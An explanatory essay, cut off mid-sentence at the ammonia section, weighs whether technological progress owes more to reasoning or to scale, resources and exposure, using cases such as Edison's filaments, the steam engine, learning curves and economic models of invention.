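# Why people credit reasoning over scale, resources and exposure when they explain technological progress

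## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A number of writers on economics, human evolution and AI hold that technology improves mostly because of circumstances, and that people habitually credit reasoning instead. By circumstances they mean how many people were working on a problem, what resources they had for trying things, and what they happened to come across. People who credit reasoning hold that a new machine, drug or process came about mostly because a person or team understood something that nobody had understood before. Historians, economists and engineers have long disagreed about which explanation is right.

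People tell the history of the electric light bulb in two ways. In the schoolbook version, Thomas Edison had a brilliant idea, a wire that glows when current runs through it, and that idea brought electric light to the world. Ege Erdil, a researcher who works on the economics of AI, told it differently in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it was easy to think of heating something until it glows, and that the hard part was finding a filament that lasted and gave off more light for the heat it wasted. Edison spent a great deal of time trying one filament after another. Even a good bulb was useless around 1880 because American homes had no electricity, so Edison also had to build power plants and run lines to the houses.

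Both versions contain an inventor and an idea. They differ over what was scarce. In the schoolbook version it was the idea, and in Erdil's it was the trials, the money and the wiring. (Erdil's telling leaves out some thinking too. Edison's team calculated that a filament of high electrical resistance would keep the cost of copper wire bearable, which narrowed the search.)

### Four terms

Reasoning means working out an answer from what one already knows, whether by deduction, theory or planning. The alternative is to try things and see what happens. Edison's team reasoned when it calculated the resistance it needed, and it experimented when it put materials into bulbs and waited for them to burn out.

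Scale is the size of the effort or economy behind a technology, measured in people, firms, output or experiments. Resources are the money, materials, equipment, energy and data that an effort can use. The two tend to grow together, but a group can have one without the other, as a thousand hobbyists with little money or a small, rich laboratory would. Tamay Besiroglu, whom Patel interviewed alongside Erdil, used the semiconductor to illustrate both. Somebody had to supply germanium crystals before anyone could experiment on them, and the economy needed enough customers to cover the fixed cost of the experiments.

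Exposure is the number and variety of problems, materials and chance results that people encounter and could learn from. Some writers call it surface area, as Erdil did in the interview when saying that more economic activity gives people "more exposed surface area to have more discoveries". Erdil argues that exposure matters because the world contains far more detail than anyone can deduce, so people have to discover the rest by observation.

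In Patel's example from cosmology, the Second World War drove the development of radio, which led to radio telescopes. The telescopes picked up a faint background radiation from the whole sky, and physicists explained it by the Big Bang. But the reasoning began well before the detection. Georges Lemaître had argued for an expanding universe from general relativity in 1927, and Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted the radiation in 1948. Exposure to the evidence then settled an argument that reasoning alone had left open.

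### Three claims that travel together

People who say that the world overrates reasoning are usually making three claims. The first is that scale, resources and exposure did more than reasoning to produce the technology we have. The second is that most people think the opposite. The third is that something other than good evidence makes them think so, and the proposed causes range from schooling to the way biographers write.

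Any of these claims can be false while another is true. The claim about progress could be true and the claim about belief false, since plenty of people, asked why some countries build jet engines and others don't, would answer "money and industry" without prompting. If the claim about progress is false, and reasoning was the main cause, then people who credit reasoning are right, but the claim about causes could still hold. A child who learned from classroom posters that geniuses make inventions would have a true belief for a poor reason. People might also overrate reasoning only because they never heard about the supply chains, in which case a favourite explanation such as vanity would be wrong.

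To show a bias, one needs evidence both about what drives progress and about what people believe drives it. Showing that clever people have a motive to praise cleverness does not show that cleverness is overrated, and even a perfect history of the steam engine would not tell us what people believe about steam engines.

"Did more" also needs defining, because an invention normally requires all of these things together. Besiroglu gives the example of food, which an economy needs but nobody would call the driver of its technology. In such cases economists compare inputs by the elasticity of output to each one, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one percent. Erdil put it at roughly 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital across the whole economy. By that measure labour counts for more, although neither could raise output indefinitely if the other stayed fixed.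 Reasoning has no agreed elasticity, partly because it is so hard to count separately from the people who do it.

How much reasoning explains depends on the comparison. The ability to reason is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference in technology between humans and chimpanzees. It is a weaker candidate for explaining progress since 1750, because brains have hardly changed since then, while population, wealth and the stock of tools have grown enormously. Reasoning could still explain some of that progress, since methods of reasoning, such as statistics, changed too. Several of the disagreements below are between people making different comparisons.

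### Against the genius, or against reasoning?

The science writer Matt Ridley makes the claim in *Collective intelligence* (2011), a short essay written when the online magazine Edge asked contributors for a scientific concept that would improve everybody's thinking. He argues that brilliant people wrongly assume brilliance is the key to human achievement, and that achievement is "entirely a networking phenomenon". Neanderthals had big brains but remained "just another kind of predatory ape". In his account, a large brain and language were necessary for civilisation but not sufficient. Trade and specialisation made the difference, because they let people combine their skills until they could do things that none of them understood. Ridley borrows the economist Leonard Read's example of a pencil, which nobody knows how to make because the knowledge is scattered among graphite miners, lumberjacks,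 factory workers and thousands of others.

Ridley cited as evidence the Pacific islands, where technology correlates with the size of the connected population, the loss of technology among the isolated people of Tasmania, and trading cities in Greece, Italy and Holland. Even if all these cases hold up, "entirely" is too strong. Comparing connected and isolated groups can show that connection matters, but not that ability makes no difference, since nobody supposes that the groups differed in ability.

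Fifteen years later, the criticism was aimed at business readers instead of scholars. In *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, a commentary for the magazine Fortune, Michael Muthukrishna (2026), a professor of economic psychology, complained of a "cultural fixation with individual genius" that once centered on Henry Ford and Bill Gates and now centers on Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He credits what he calls the collective brain, the societies, networks and platforms through which people pass on information and learn. In a wider sense, the idea is that a population's inventiveness depends on its size, its connections and what it has inherited, as well as on individual ability. His main cases are calculus, which Newton and Leibniz found separately, and natural selection, which Alfred Russel Wallace reached independently of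 Darwin. Muthukrishna accepts that individual intelligence plays a part, so his article is the milder of the two. He also recommends software from a company he advises, though that bears on the article's management tips more than on its history.

Ridley and Muthukrishna both argue that no individual is indispensable, but this doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant. Newton and Leibniz both reasoned their way to calculus, which is evidence that its discovery didn't depend on either one of them, not that mathematics advances by money, trial or luck. Someone could accept everything in Muthukrishna's article and still hold that progress comes mostly from reasoning, spread over many people.

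A more radical version of the claim is that reasoning itself gets too much credit. In January 2021, a user called George3d6 asked on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss rationality and AI, whether anyone there had argued that technology is limited mainly by shortages of material things. George3d6 suggested that people's power over the material world might be limited by resources, including physical labour and electricity, rather than by "Reason". On this account, a technology leaps forward when somebody gets lucky by experimenting in the right direction, and afterwards everyone says that the lucky ones were smarter. George3d6 added that technology depends on theory less than people think, since most of it would work without general relativity and much else in physics after the nineteenth century. George3d6 did not try to prove any of this, and conceded in the comments that, after enough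 questioning, the honest answer would probably be to have no idea what the bottleneck is.

A longer essay by the same writer followed that June, and it did offer arguments. One was that much of discovery is waiting. A physicist with a perfect mind might still need four days for a shipment of niobium and a month for the money to buy more. The most interesting argument was historical. Early twentieth-century physics drew on a pool of perhaps a few hundred thousand well-off European and American men. The pool now includes billions of people, and the writer estimated that it had grown a hundredfold even after heavy discounts for poor schooling and discrimination. A physicist in 1950 would have expected great progress from so much added intelligence, but the writer judged that physics had relatively stagnated over the next seventy years, and that the progress it did make came mainly from large,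 expensive experiments.

The figures are guesses, as the writer more or less admitted. A bigger problem is that the argument weakens the case for scale as much as the case for reasoning. A hundred times as many potential physicists means a larger effort as well as a cleverer one. If physics slowed down anyway, having more people didn't prevent it either, and the argument supports only the importance of resources or the possibility that the remaining problems are harder.

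### The early objections

People in both discussions objected that the view leaves human success unexplained. One person who answered the January question argued that a human brain runs on a few watts and that access to resources does not seem to be what separates humans from other animals. Humans won by being smarter and better at coordinating. Better technology has also beaten greater resources in conflicts between human groups, as when a machine gun, which takes little metal to make, defeats an army without one.

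This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only matter counts, but as a defence of reasoning it has a gap, which its writer noticed. The machine gun shows that technology beats raw material, but the dispute is over whether reasoning produces technology. On that question, the writer relies on it seeming "really obvious" that some minds are better at inventing than others in the same surroundings. The comparison between species is stronger, but Ridley, who had already said that the large brain was necessary, could easily accept it. George3d6 responded in June that intelligence filled one evolutionary niche and that more of it need not do better, just as a bear three times the size need not be more successful. That response addresses what extra intelligence would add, but doesn't explain how humans got here.

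Another answer in the January discussion took the opposite view from the question and called reason "by far the dominant bottleneck". It argued that anyone can send a DNA sequence to a company and get the protein back, so protein-based technology lacks only a good enough theory of how proteins behave. When challenged, its writer stated the claim more exactly, saying that for most problems in the developed world, some amount of reasoning, possibly enormous, would solve them with existing resources. George3d6 replied that only experiments can show how proteins behave in living cells, and that people believe otherwise because they hear from the winners. If one reseller in a hundred picks a product that sells, that reseller makes a video about method while the other ninety-nine keep quiet.

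The two were partly talking past each other. Enough reasoning could solve a problem even if the claim about progress is right, because that claim concerns what produced progress in the past, when nobody had so much reasoning available. Later work on proteins partly supports both positions. By 2022 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, which the June essay's author would hardly have forecast. It learned to do so from structures that laboratories had spent some fifty years determining by experiment.

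A reader of the June essay suggested making the disagreement precise by analogy with Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a computation. Let *x* be the share of an invention's development time spent on things other than thinking, such as smelting, shipping or running a trial. Instant, perfect thinking would remove the other 1 − *x*, so the work could go at most 1/*x* times as fast. That limit is twofold if *x* is a half and twentyfold if it is a twentieth. The disagreement is then about how large *x* is and whether better thinking can reduce it. Those who rate reasoning highly think it can, because a better thinker needs fewer experiments and finds faster suppliers.

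One contributor to the January discussion agreed with the question's premise and made a similar estimate. An animal has a limited set of actions open to it. If it already picks one that is 95 percent as good as the best, a bigger brain can add only the last 5 percent. This arithmetic works if the set of actions is fixed, but inventing something adds to the set. A further complaint was that "reason" was being used for at least three things: the intelligence of individual engineers, concepts such as the controlled trial, and the quality of institutions. Two organisations with the same resources can differ greatly in what they invent, perhaps because they are run differently. By the definitions above, a controlled trial is a hybrid, because it is reasoning about how to learn from trying things.

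The economist Bryan Caplan criticised Ridley on different grounds at Econlib (2012). Ridley had given a lecture in honour of Julian Simon, an economist who argued that more people means more invention. He disagreed with Simon on one point, arguing that how well people communicate matters more than how many there are, and concluded from this that stupid people are just as important as clever ones. Caplan thought the first step odd and the second "frankly an absurd leap". Two people linked by Skype would not invent much, and neither would a trillion in solitary confinement, so numbers and communication must both matter. If ideas come from people meeting, numbers should matter more than proportionally, because doubling a group from ten to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. To dispute the claim about intelligence, Caplan asked Ridley to name the most creative living person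 with an IQ under 100.

Ridley replied in the comments, describing an acquaintance who can mend or adjust almost anything but could never pass an exam. He said most innovation consists of tiny unplanned improvements by people like that. He conceded that 10,000 people are much better than 5,000, but doubted that a billion are better than 500 million. I.Q. scores aside, Caplan has the stronger argument. The fact that people who can't pass exams contribute to innovation doesn't show that they contribute as much as others. And as another commenter pointed out, Ridley's examples of small places that led the world, including Athens and Genoa, drew migrants and trade from far beyond their walls.

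### Who is supposed to believe the opposite?

Caplan also asked who had ever even hinted that lonely geniuses are the crucial ingredient, a question the other critics did not raise. One commenter named Ayn Rand, in whose novel *Atlas Shrugged* society collapses when its most able people go on strike. Rand is a fair example, but one novelist doesn't show that most people hold this view.

The critics disagree about who holds the mistaken belief. Ridley attributes it to brilliant people and, in the reply to Caplan, to "academic types", himself included. Muthukrishna attributes it to the media and the public. The writer Venkatesh Rao (2021), in *75. Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, accused clever people, chiefly those who worry about superintelligent machines, of overestimating "the cosmic importance of cleverness". Patel described journalists who want to cover AI and ask which crucial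 person they should talk to, whereas people who know the field talk about how much went into getting it this far. Besiroglu similarly complained that people tell the story of Newton without mentioning whoever made the lenses and telescopes that supplied the data.

The LessWrong answer about proteins shows that at least one person holds the belief in a strong form. The rest of the evidence is anecdote, some of it quite plausible, about professors, reporters and the members of one forum. None of these writers asked a sample of people to divide the credit for an invention, so the claim that people hold this belief has much weaker support than the confidence of those who make it would suggest. The opposing camp may also be easy to misread. Erdil remarked that people sometimes take him and Besiroglu to be saying that research doesn't matter, when their view is that it matters less than some other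 things and is not enough on its own.

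## How can scale, resources and exposure produce new technology?

An inventor who knows no more than anyone else can still succeed by making more attempts. Suppose each attempt works with probability *p*, and the results of the other attempts do not change that probability. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one attempt in 10,000 works, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of success. An industry whose members make 10,000 attempts between them has a 63 percent chance. Whoever succeeds may have thought no harder than the others.

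If one person chooses attempts ten times as well, so that one in 1,000 works, that person has a 9.5 percent chance of success with 100 attempts. Someone with ordinary judgement would need 1,000 attempts to have the same chance. The figures match because, when *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), which depends only on *np*, the expected number of successes. While success is unlikely, the chance is roughly *np*. Choosing ten times as well therefore raises the chance about as much as making ten times as many attempts, and one would have to count the failures to tell which of the two produced a success.

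The economist F. M. Scherer gives a few such counts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Edison is often said to have tested 1,600 filament materials. In the search that led to nylon, DuPont's chemists made 81 polyamides in 1934 and continued work on five of them. By this crude measure, DuPont needed about a twentieth as many attempts as Edison, though its chemists may have had an easier problem rather than better judgement.

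Resources limit *n*, since the number of attempts an effort can afford is its budget divided by the cost of each. Money also lets people make attempts at the same time. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that the US Air Force should back several competing designs when it wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply. In a later example of Nelson's, which Scherer reworks, a prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of being a good design. A good design takes another $50 million to finish and a bad one another $100 million. With one prototype, the project costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. With two, it costs $88 million and takes 51 months, because the government can more often avoid finishing a bad design. Scherer points out that building at most three prototypes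 one after another, and stopping at the first good one, lowers the cost to about $80 million but takes nearly 66 months.

Backing several methods at once can be worthwhile even when the people choosing between them reason well. In 1942 the American authorities were backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million. Some of the best physicists in the world advised them, yet the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 the authorities had cancelled its production plant. Reasoning had produced a short list, but the authorities had to spend a great deal of money to find out which methods on it would work in time.

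Each additional attempt adds less than the one before, however. Scherer calculates that if each trial has a one in a hundred chance of success, 108 trials give a 66 percent chance of at least one success and 264 trials give 93 percent, so the last 156 trials add only 27 percentage points. Real attempts also overlap. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 prizes, and found that about 36 of every 100 throws landed on a prize that an earlier throw had already hit. The overlap would be worse if the throwers all aimed at the same part of the board, as researchers do when a single organisation favours one approach. For the same reason, a thousand chemists who learned from the same textbook may make far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

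### When reasoning wins

A little more judgement can make up for somewhat fewer attempts, and vice versa, but people can't always get more of both. If a machine's design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 2²⁰ possible designs, or about a million. If only one works, a workshop that builds 1,000 different prototypes at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. An engineer with a good theory can easily settle ten of the choices in advance. That leaves only 1,024 designs, so the same 1,000 prototypes give a 98 percent chance. Without the theory, the workshop would need about a thousand times as many prototypes to do as well, and few projects can increase their budget that much.

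The gap widens quickly with the size of the problem, because each additional choice doubles the number of designs. In a traditional drug screening campaign, robots test 50,000 to 500,000 compounds for some useful effect, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* (2026), while the number of possible drug-like molecules probably exceeds 10⁶⁰. No increase in scale will let chemists test more than a tiny fraction of these. They have to choose what to test, so they always rely on some reasoning, or at least on inherited knowledge of which kinds of molecule are worth trying.

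Choosing carefully what to test helps only when there are too many possibilities to test them all. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026) describes a program that chooses which molecules a computer should simulate when looking for ones that fit a given protein. According to the paper, no such method can find more promising molecules in a fixed collection than simulating every one would. The program helps by making it possible to search a larger collection. It searched 13.2 billion molecules, while the brute-force search used for comparison had covered 1.7 billion.

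Trial and error can also do much better than the million-design example suggests. If the 20 choices don't affect one another, and each correct one makes the machine work slightly better, the workshop can change one choice at a time and keep whatever helps. It then needs about 20 tests instead of a million, and no theory. This works less well when the choices interact, because a change that helps one design can harm another. Fleming and Sorenson (2004) argued in *Science as a map in technological search* that science helps inventors most in these cases, by leading them to useful combinations and away from fruitless ones, and their analysis of patents supported this. Reasoning therefore probably matters more in some technologies than in others.

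The trials formula also assumes that people recognise a success when they get one. That is easy with a light bulb that is still burning after a week, but drug researchers can't tell directly whether a molecule will cure people, so they depend on tests in cells and animals, which predict the result in humans with varying accuracy. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the consequences. Each candidate drug in the model has a true quality and a test score, and researchers go on only with candidates that score above a cut-off. The correlation between score and quality measures how well the test predicts. Over much of the range examined, raising that correlation by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5, say) improved the share of good drugs among those selected more than testing ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was low, even testing a thousand times as many hardly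 helped, because most of the extra high scorers were false positives.

Scannell and Bosley offer this as a possible explanation for why the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as chemists became able to make and test far more molecules per dollar. They suggest that the most predictive tests had already led to cures and fallen out of use, leaving researchers with the diseases for which prediction is poor. This is a hypothesis, since companies rarely measure the correlations directly, but the model shows that testing vastly more molecules could achieve very little. It doesn't show that reasoning would have done better, because a strain of mouse may predict human results well without anyone understanding why, and researchers find such mice partly by trying them.

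### Getting cheaper by making more

Besides allowing more attempts at invention, scale can improve a technology that already exists, because people get better at making things as they make more of them. Economists call this learning by doing. The usual formula is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aircraft in 1936. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) write the cost of a unit as *B* × *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is the total number of units made so far and *B* and *w* are constants. Each doubling of *x* then cuts the cost by the same percentage. According to the statistics website Our World in Data, the cost of solar panels has fallen 20 percent per doubling for more than four decades, so *w* is about 0.32. Ten doublings at that rate reduce the cost to about 11 percent of the original. They also require total output to grow 1,024-fold, so a young industry can double its total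 several times in a few years, while an old one may take decades to double it once.

Solar panels got cheaper as more of them were made, but this does not prove that making them lowered the cost, because falling costs can also increase output. In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines an industry in which outside science cuts costs by 20 percent every two years, however much the industry produces. If every 20 percent cut in price doubles sales, total output will also double every two years. A graph of cost against output would then show a perfect 20 percent learning curve, even though experience in production had not lowered costs at all.

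Separating the two explanations requires a case in which output changed for reasons other than price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American arms production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the fighting rather than on price. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car kept falling even as monthly output dropped, which fits the idea that accumulated experience matters. Across all the ships, aircraft, vehicles and munitions it covers, the paper attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. According to Clancy, experience accounted for 67 percent of the fall in labour hours, 40 percent of the fall in unit costs and 46 percent of the fall in contract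 prices.

This is good evidence that scale lowers costs, but "experience" in the study covers everything that grew along with total output, including research and new equipment. Lafond and colleagues review an earlier study of Liberty ships, which found that shipyards had become more productive mostly because they had acquired more capital. They also review a study of the chemical industry, in which costs followed experience most closely for the products on which the company had run specific research projects. The company may have learned from its large output where research would pay, in which case scale and reasoning both helped lower costs.

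But a learning curve doesn't, in principle, require understanding. Clancy describes a model by Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell in which a factory's process has 100 steps, each with a productivity drawn at random. The firm occasionally changes a step without knowing what will happen, and keeps the change if total productivity rises. Progress is quick at first, since about half of all changes to an average step improve it, and slows as good steps become harder to beat. When each change also disturbs four other steps, the result looks much like Wright's law for most of the factory's life. Output in the model stays constant, so falling prices can't have produced the curve by raising output. The model shows that blind tinkering could produce a learning curve, but it doesn't show how much real factories tinker blindly.

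### Ideas as a fixed cost

A second economy of scale comes from the size of the market. Developing a new product costs the same whether a company sells a thousand units or a million. If the research costs $100 million and the company earns $10 per unit before research costs, it breaks even at ten million units. With only one million buyers, no company will do the research, however clever its engineers are, but with a hundred million it is well worth doing. An old idea may therefore become a technology only when the market grows, and it will then look like a new idea.

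Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on a related property of ideas. Most things, such as machines, are rival, meaning that one person's use of them prevents someone else's. A design is non-rival, because any number of factories can use it at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each dose uses up ingredients, but the recipe had to be discovered only once and can be used for every child who needs it.

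Romer illustrates the consequence with a computer disk drive. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's article has trillions, apparently by mistake.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the total to 4 million using the same design. If the engineers had also spent twice as long on the design and produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million, so doubling every input would triple the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it arises because the company can reuse the design at no extra cost.

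In Romer's theory, a larger market makes research more profitable and growth faster. Ridley's Pacific islands are one test of whether this happens in practice. But Romer denied that population is the right measure of scale. In his model, growth depends on human capital, roughly the number of trained people and how much training they have, and an economy with too little of it may not grow at all, however large its population. A large stock of trained people is also a large capacity for reasoning, so the theory gives no support to the view that reasoning is unimportant. The theory also doesn't specify how the ideas come about. Romer attributed better technology to "trial and error, experimentation, refinement, and scientific investigation" without trying to determine how much each contributed.

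Copying a design is also very different from coordinating the people who produce one. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *You cannot scale creativity* (2012), recalled believing as a teenager that the Soviet Union was bound to win at technology because it could put a thousand scientists on any problem. He came to think that this confused making more copies with having more ideas. Software costs the same to write whether one person uses it or a hundred million do, but the engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Lemire also cites a study by Abramo and colleagues in which larger groups of researchers produced no more per head than small ones. That is evidence against economies of scale in research groups, but not against the idea that more researchers produce more research, because on those figures twice as many researchers still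 produced twice as much.

### Accidents and the people who notice them

The trials formula also applies to exposure, even when nobody is trying to invent anything. Each use of a product is a trial in which something unexpected may happen. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses and each customer uses the product once, a manufacturer with 100 customers will probably never hear of it. A manufacturer with a million customers can expect about 100 cases, which may be enough to see what they have in common.

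Wider use also brings more things together. There are 161,700 ways to choose three materials from 100 and about 1.3 million ways to choose three from 200, so doubling the number of materials gives roughly eight times as many combinations. A bigger economy exposes people to more of these combinations without anyone having to plan it, but most are useless, so people also have more to ignore.

People can learn from an accident only if they notice it. Let *p* be the chance that a single use produces a revealing accident, and *s* the chance that the observer recognises it and follows it up. The chance of at least one discovery in *n* uses is then 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 uses, that chance is 63 percent if people recognise and follow up every such accident, 9.5 percent if they do so for one in ten, and 1 percent if they do so for one in a hundred. A tenfold increase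 in use almost exactly makes up for a tenfold drop in *s*. If nobody is prepared to recognise the accident, *s* is zero and more use does not raise the chance of discovery.

The best-documented example is a car assembly plant that Levitt, List and Syverson followed through its first year after a major redesign, in a study Clancy describes. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, following a learning curve, although the plant installed no important new technology that year. In one case, workers and inspectors noticed that two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly. They traced this to a moulded part whose shape varied, and fixed it by slightly changing the chemical composition of the plastic. In another case, a part kept coming loose, so managers changed the assembly procedure and had other workers check the bolt. When a second shift started later in the year, its defect rate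 on its first full day, after a week's training, was the same as the first shift's. By then the knowledge was in the plant's procedures as well as in the heads of the people who had acquired it.

Nobody could have deduced from first principles that those two parts would fit badly, so the plant had to build cars to find out. But finding the bad fit did not reveal its cause. Somebody had to connect it with variation in a mould, and then know enough about plastics to change the recipe. The cosmic radiation from Patel's interview is an even clearer case. When Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked it up with a radio antenna in 1964, they took it for a fault and cleaned pigeon droppings out of the equipment. They understood what they had found only after hearing from physicists at Princeton, who had predicted such radiation and were preparing to look for it.

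### Which mattered more?

In the exposure formula, accidents are worthless without observers and observers are worthless without accidents. Economists call inputs complementary when each limits the result in this way, so that adding only one of them soon stops helping. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. (More exactly, it is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The elasticity of output is a different quantity.)

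A standard formula makes this concrete. Let *R* be the amount of reasoning, *E* the amount of experiment and *Y* the output of new technology, and give the two inputs equal weight:

*Y* = (½*R*^*r* + ½*E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of *R* × *E*. In this example, both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Reasoning then increases 100-fold while experiments stay at 1.

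| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 100 times the reasoning | Output with unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30.25 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raises output tenfold. At 0.5, it doesn't quite double output, and even infinite reasoning could only double it. The analogy with Amdahl's law gave the same limit for a project that spends half its time on things other than thinking, because the formula is the same. The table would be identical with the two inputs exchanged, so multiplying the experiments by 100 without increasing the reasoning would raise output by the same amounts.

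Nobody knows the elasticity for invention in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that it is 1, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3, because wages make up about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. Under these assumptions, a hundred times the thinking would produce about 25 times the research effort. But wages are a rough guide to the weight of thinking, since they also pay for the hours people spend running equipment. The elasticity is hard to measure even within one industry. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted this kind of formula to four AI companies and got either 2.58 or about zero, depending on how they measured the experimental input.

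The elasticity also determines whether historians can divide up the credit. Suppose that over a century reasoning grew tenfold and experiments grew a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 1, output rises about 32-fold, and whichever input is counted first, reasoning contributes a factor of 3.2 and experiments a factor of 10. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises about 18-fold, and the order matters. Counting reasoning first gives it a factor of 1.8 and experiments a factor of 10, while counting experiments first gives them a factor of 2 and reasoning a factor of 9. No fact determines which calculation is correct, so two historians could agree on every event of the century and still disagree about which input mattered more.

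Saying that an input "mattered" can refer to its total contribution, which is what would be lost without it, or to its marginal contribution, which is what a little more of it would add. In the economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a hundred units of reasoning and one of experiment, one percent more reasoning would raise output by about 0.01 percent, while one percent more experiment would raise it by about 0.99 percent. Yet output would fall to zero if either input disappeared, so each one's total contribution is 100 percent of output, and the two add up to 200 percent.

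Marginal contributions needn't add up to 100 percent either. In Romer's disk-drive company, doubling the factories and workers doubles the output, so paying them for what they add at the margin would use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the designers, who also add to the output. Jones points out that this holds for ideas generally. For anyone to earn a return from an idea, some other input must receive less than it adds.

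Several arguments about reasoning concern its total contribution to technology, and several others concern its marginal contribution. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is about the total, because it considers what would remain if most of the reasoning were taken away. Edison's critics are usually talking about the marginal contribution. They argue that so many people could already think of heating a wire that another clever person would have added less than another thousand filaments. Both claims can be true, because reasoning can contribute a lot in total even when a little more of it would add little.

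## Did major technologies come from theory or from repeated trial?

To learn how much inventors reasoned and how much they simply tried things, one has to look at particular inventions, because formulas can't settle the question. For each invention, one has to ask what somebody worked out in advance, what they had to test, how many tests it took and who paid.

### The steam engine

People who think theory is overrated cite the steam engine, because engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone properly understood them. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had one pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of what limits such engines, and physicists did not settle the laws of thermodynamics until the 1850s.

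Newcomen's engine depended on earlier science about air pressure. Steam filled a cylinder and condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. It is hard to see why anyone would build this without knowing that air exerts pressure. Evangelista Torricelli had argued in the 1640s that it does. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out from under a piston and showed that a team of men could not hold it back, and in 1690 Denis Papin moved a small piston by boiling and cooling water beneath it. Anyone who knew this work could calculate the force available. Air exerts nearly 15 pounds of pressure per square inch, so the force on a 21-inch-wide piston, the size used in the 1712 engine, is at most about 5,000 pounds. Historians don't know how much of this work Newcomen had read.

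The calculation did not help with making a piston airtight or cooling a large cylinder quickly. Newcomen and his partner, John Calley, spent about ten years on those problems, and nobody recorded how many versions they built. They were also lucky. According to Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew them, cold water once leaked into the cylinder through a badly mended flaw, and the steam condensed so suddenly that the piston wrecked part of the machine. After that they sprayed cold water in on purpose. Their customers were mine owners, who could tolerate a very wasteful engine because they had plenty of coal at the pithead.

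Two later improvements to Newcomen's steam engine allow a rough comparison of trial and reasoning. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, changed one thing at a time in more than a hundred trials, and about doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's design without any new principle. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model engine in the winter of 1763 when he measured the steam it used per stroke and found it was several times what the cylinder could hold. The excess went into reheating the metal after the cold spray had cooled it. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, which roughly doubled the efficiency again. Watt's idea therefore improved efficiency about as much as Smeaton's trials did, although he had it only after taking measurements.

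Watt's engine took another eleven years to enter commercial use. John Roebuck, an ironmaster, took on about £1,000 of Watt's debts and then went bankrupt, and the manufacturer Matthew Boulton paid for the rest of the work. Watt's pistons leaked until John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders with a machine he had invented for boring cannon.

That last step depended on people who could work metal precisely, and some economic historians think such people explain much of the Industrial Revolution. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compared industrial growth across English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in places that started with low wages and high mechanical skills, while literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. In an earlier version, they found that wages and skills strongly explained the growth of textiles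 in particular. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers of the period and argued that their many small adjustments made the famous inventions productive.

This result fits neither side's account well. One would expect literacy to matter more if book learning had been decisive, and banks and coal to matter more if resources had been. A millwright's skill comes largely from earlier trials, many of them other people's, but applying it to a machine that nobody has built before takes thought. The comparison is also limited because it covers only 41 counties, and the data concern where industry grew within England, not who invented the machines or why they did so in Britain.

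### Ammonia

In the synthesis of ammonia, the theory and most of the testing fell to different people, which makes them easier to tell apart. Farmers needed nitrogen fertiliser. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but it hardly reacts with anything, and Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, wanted to combine it directly with hydrogen:

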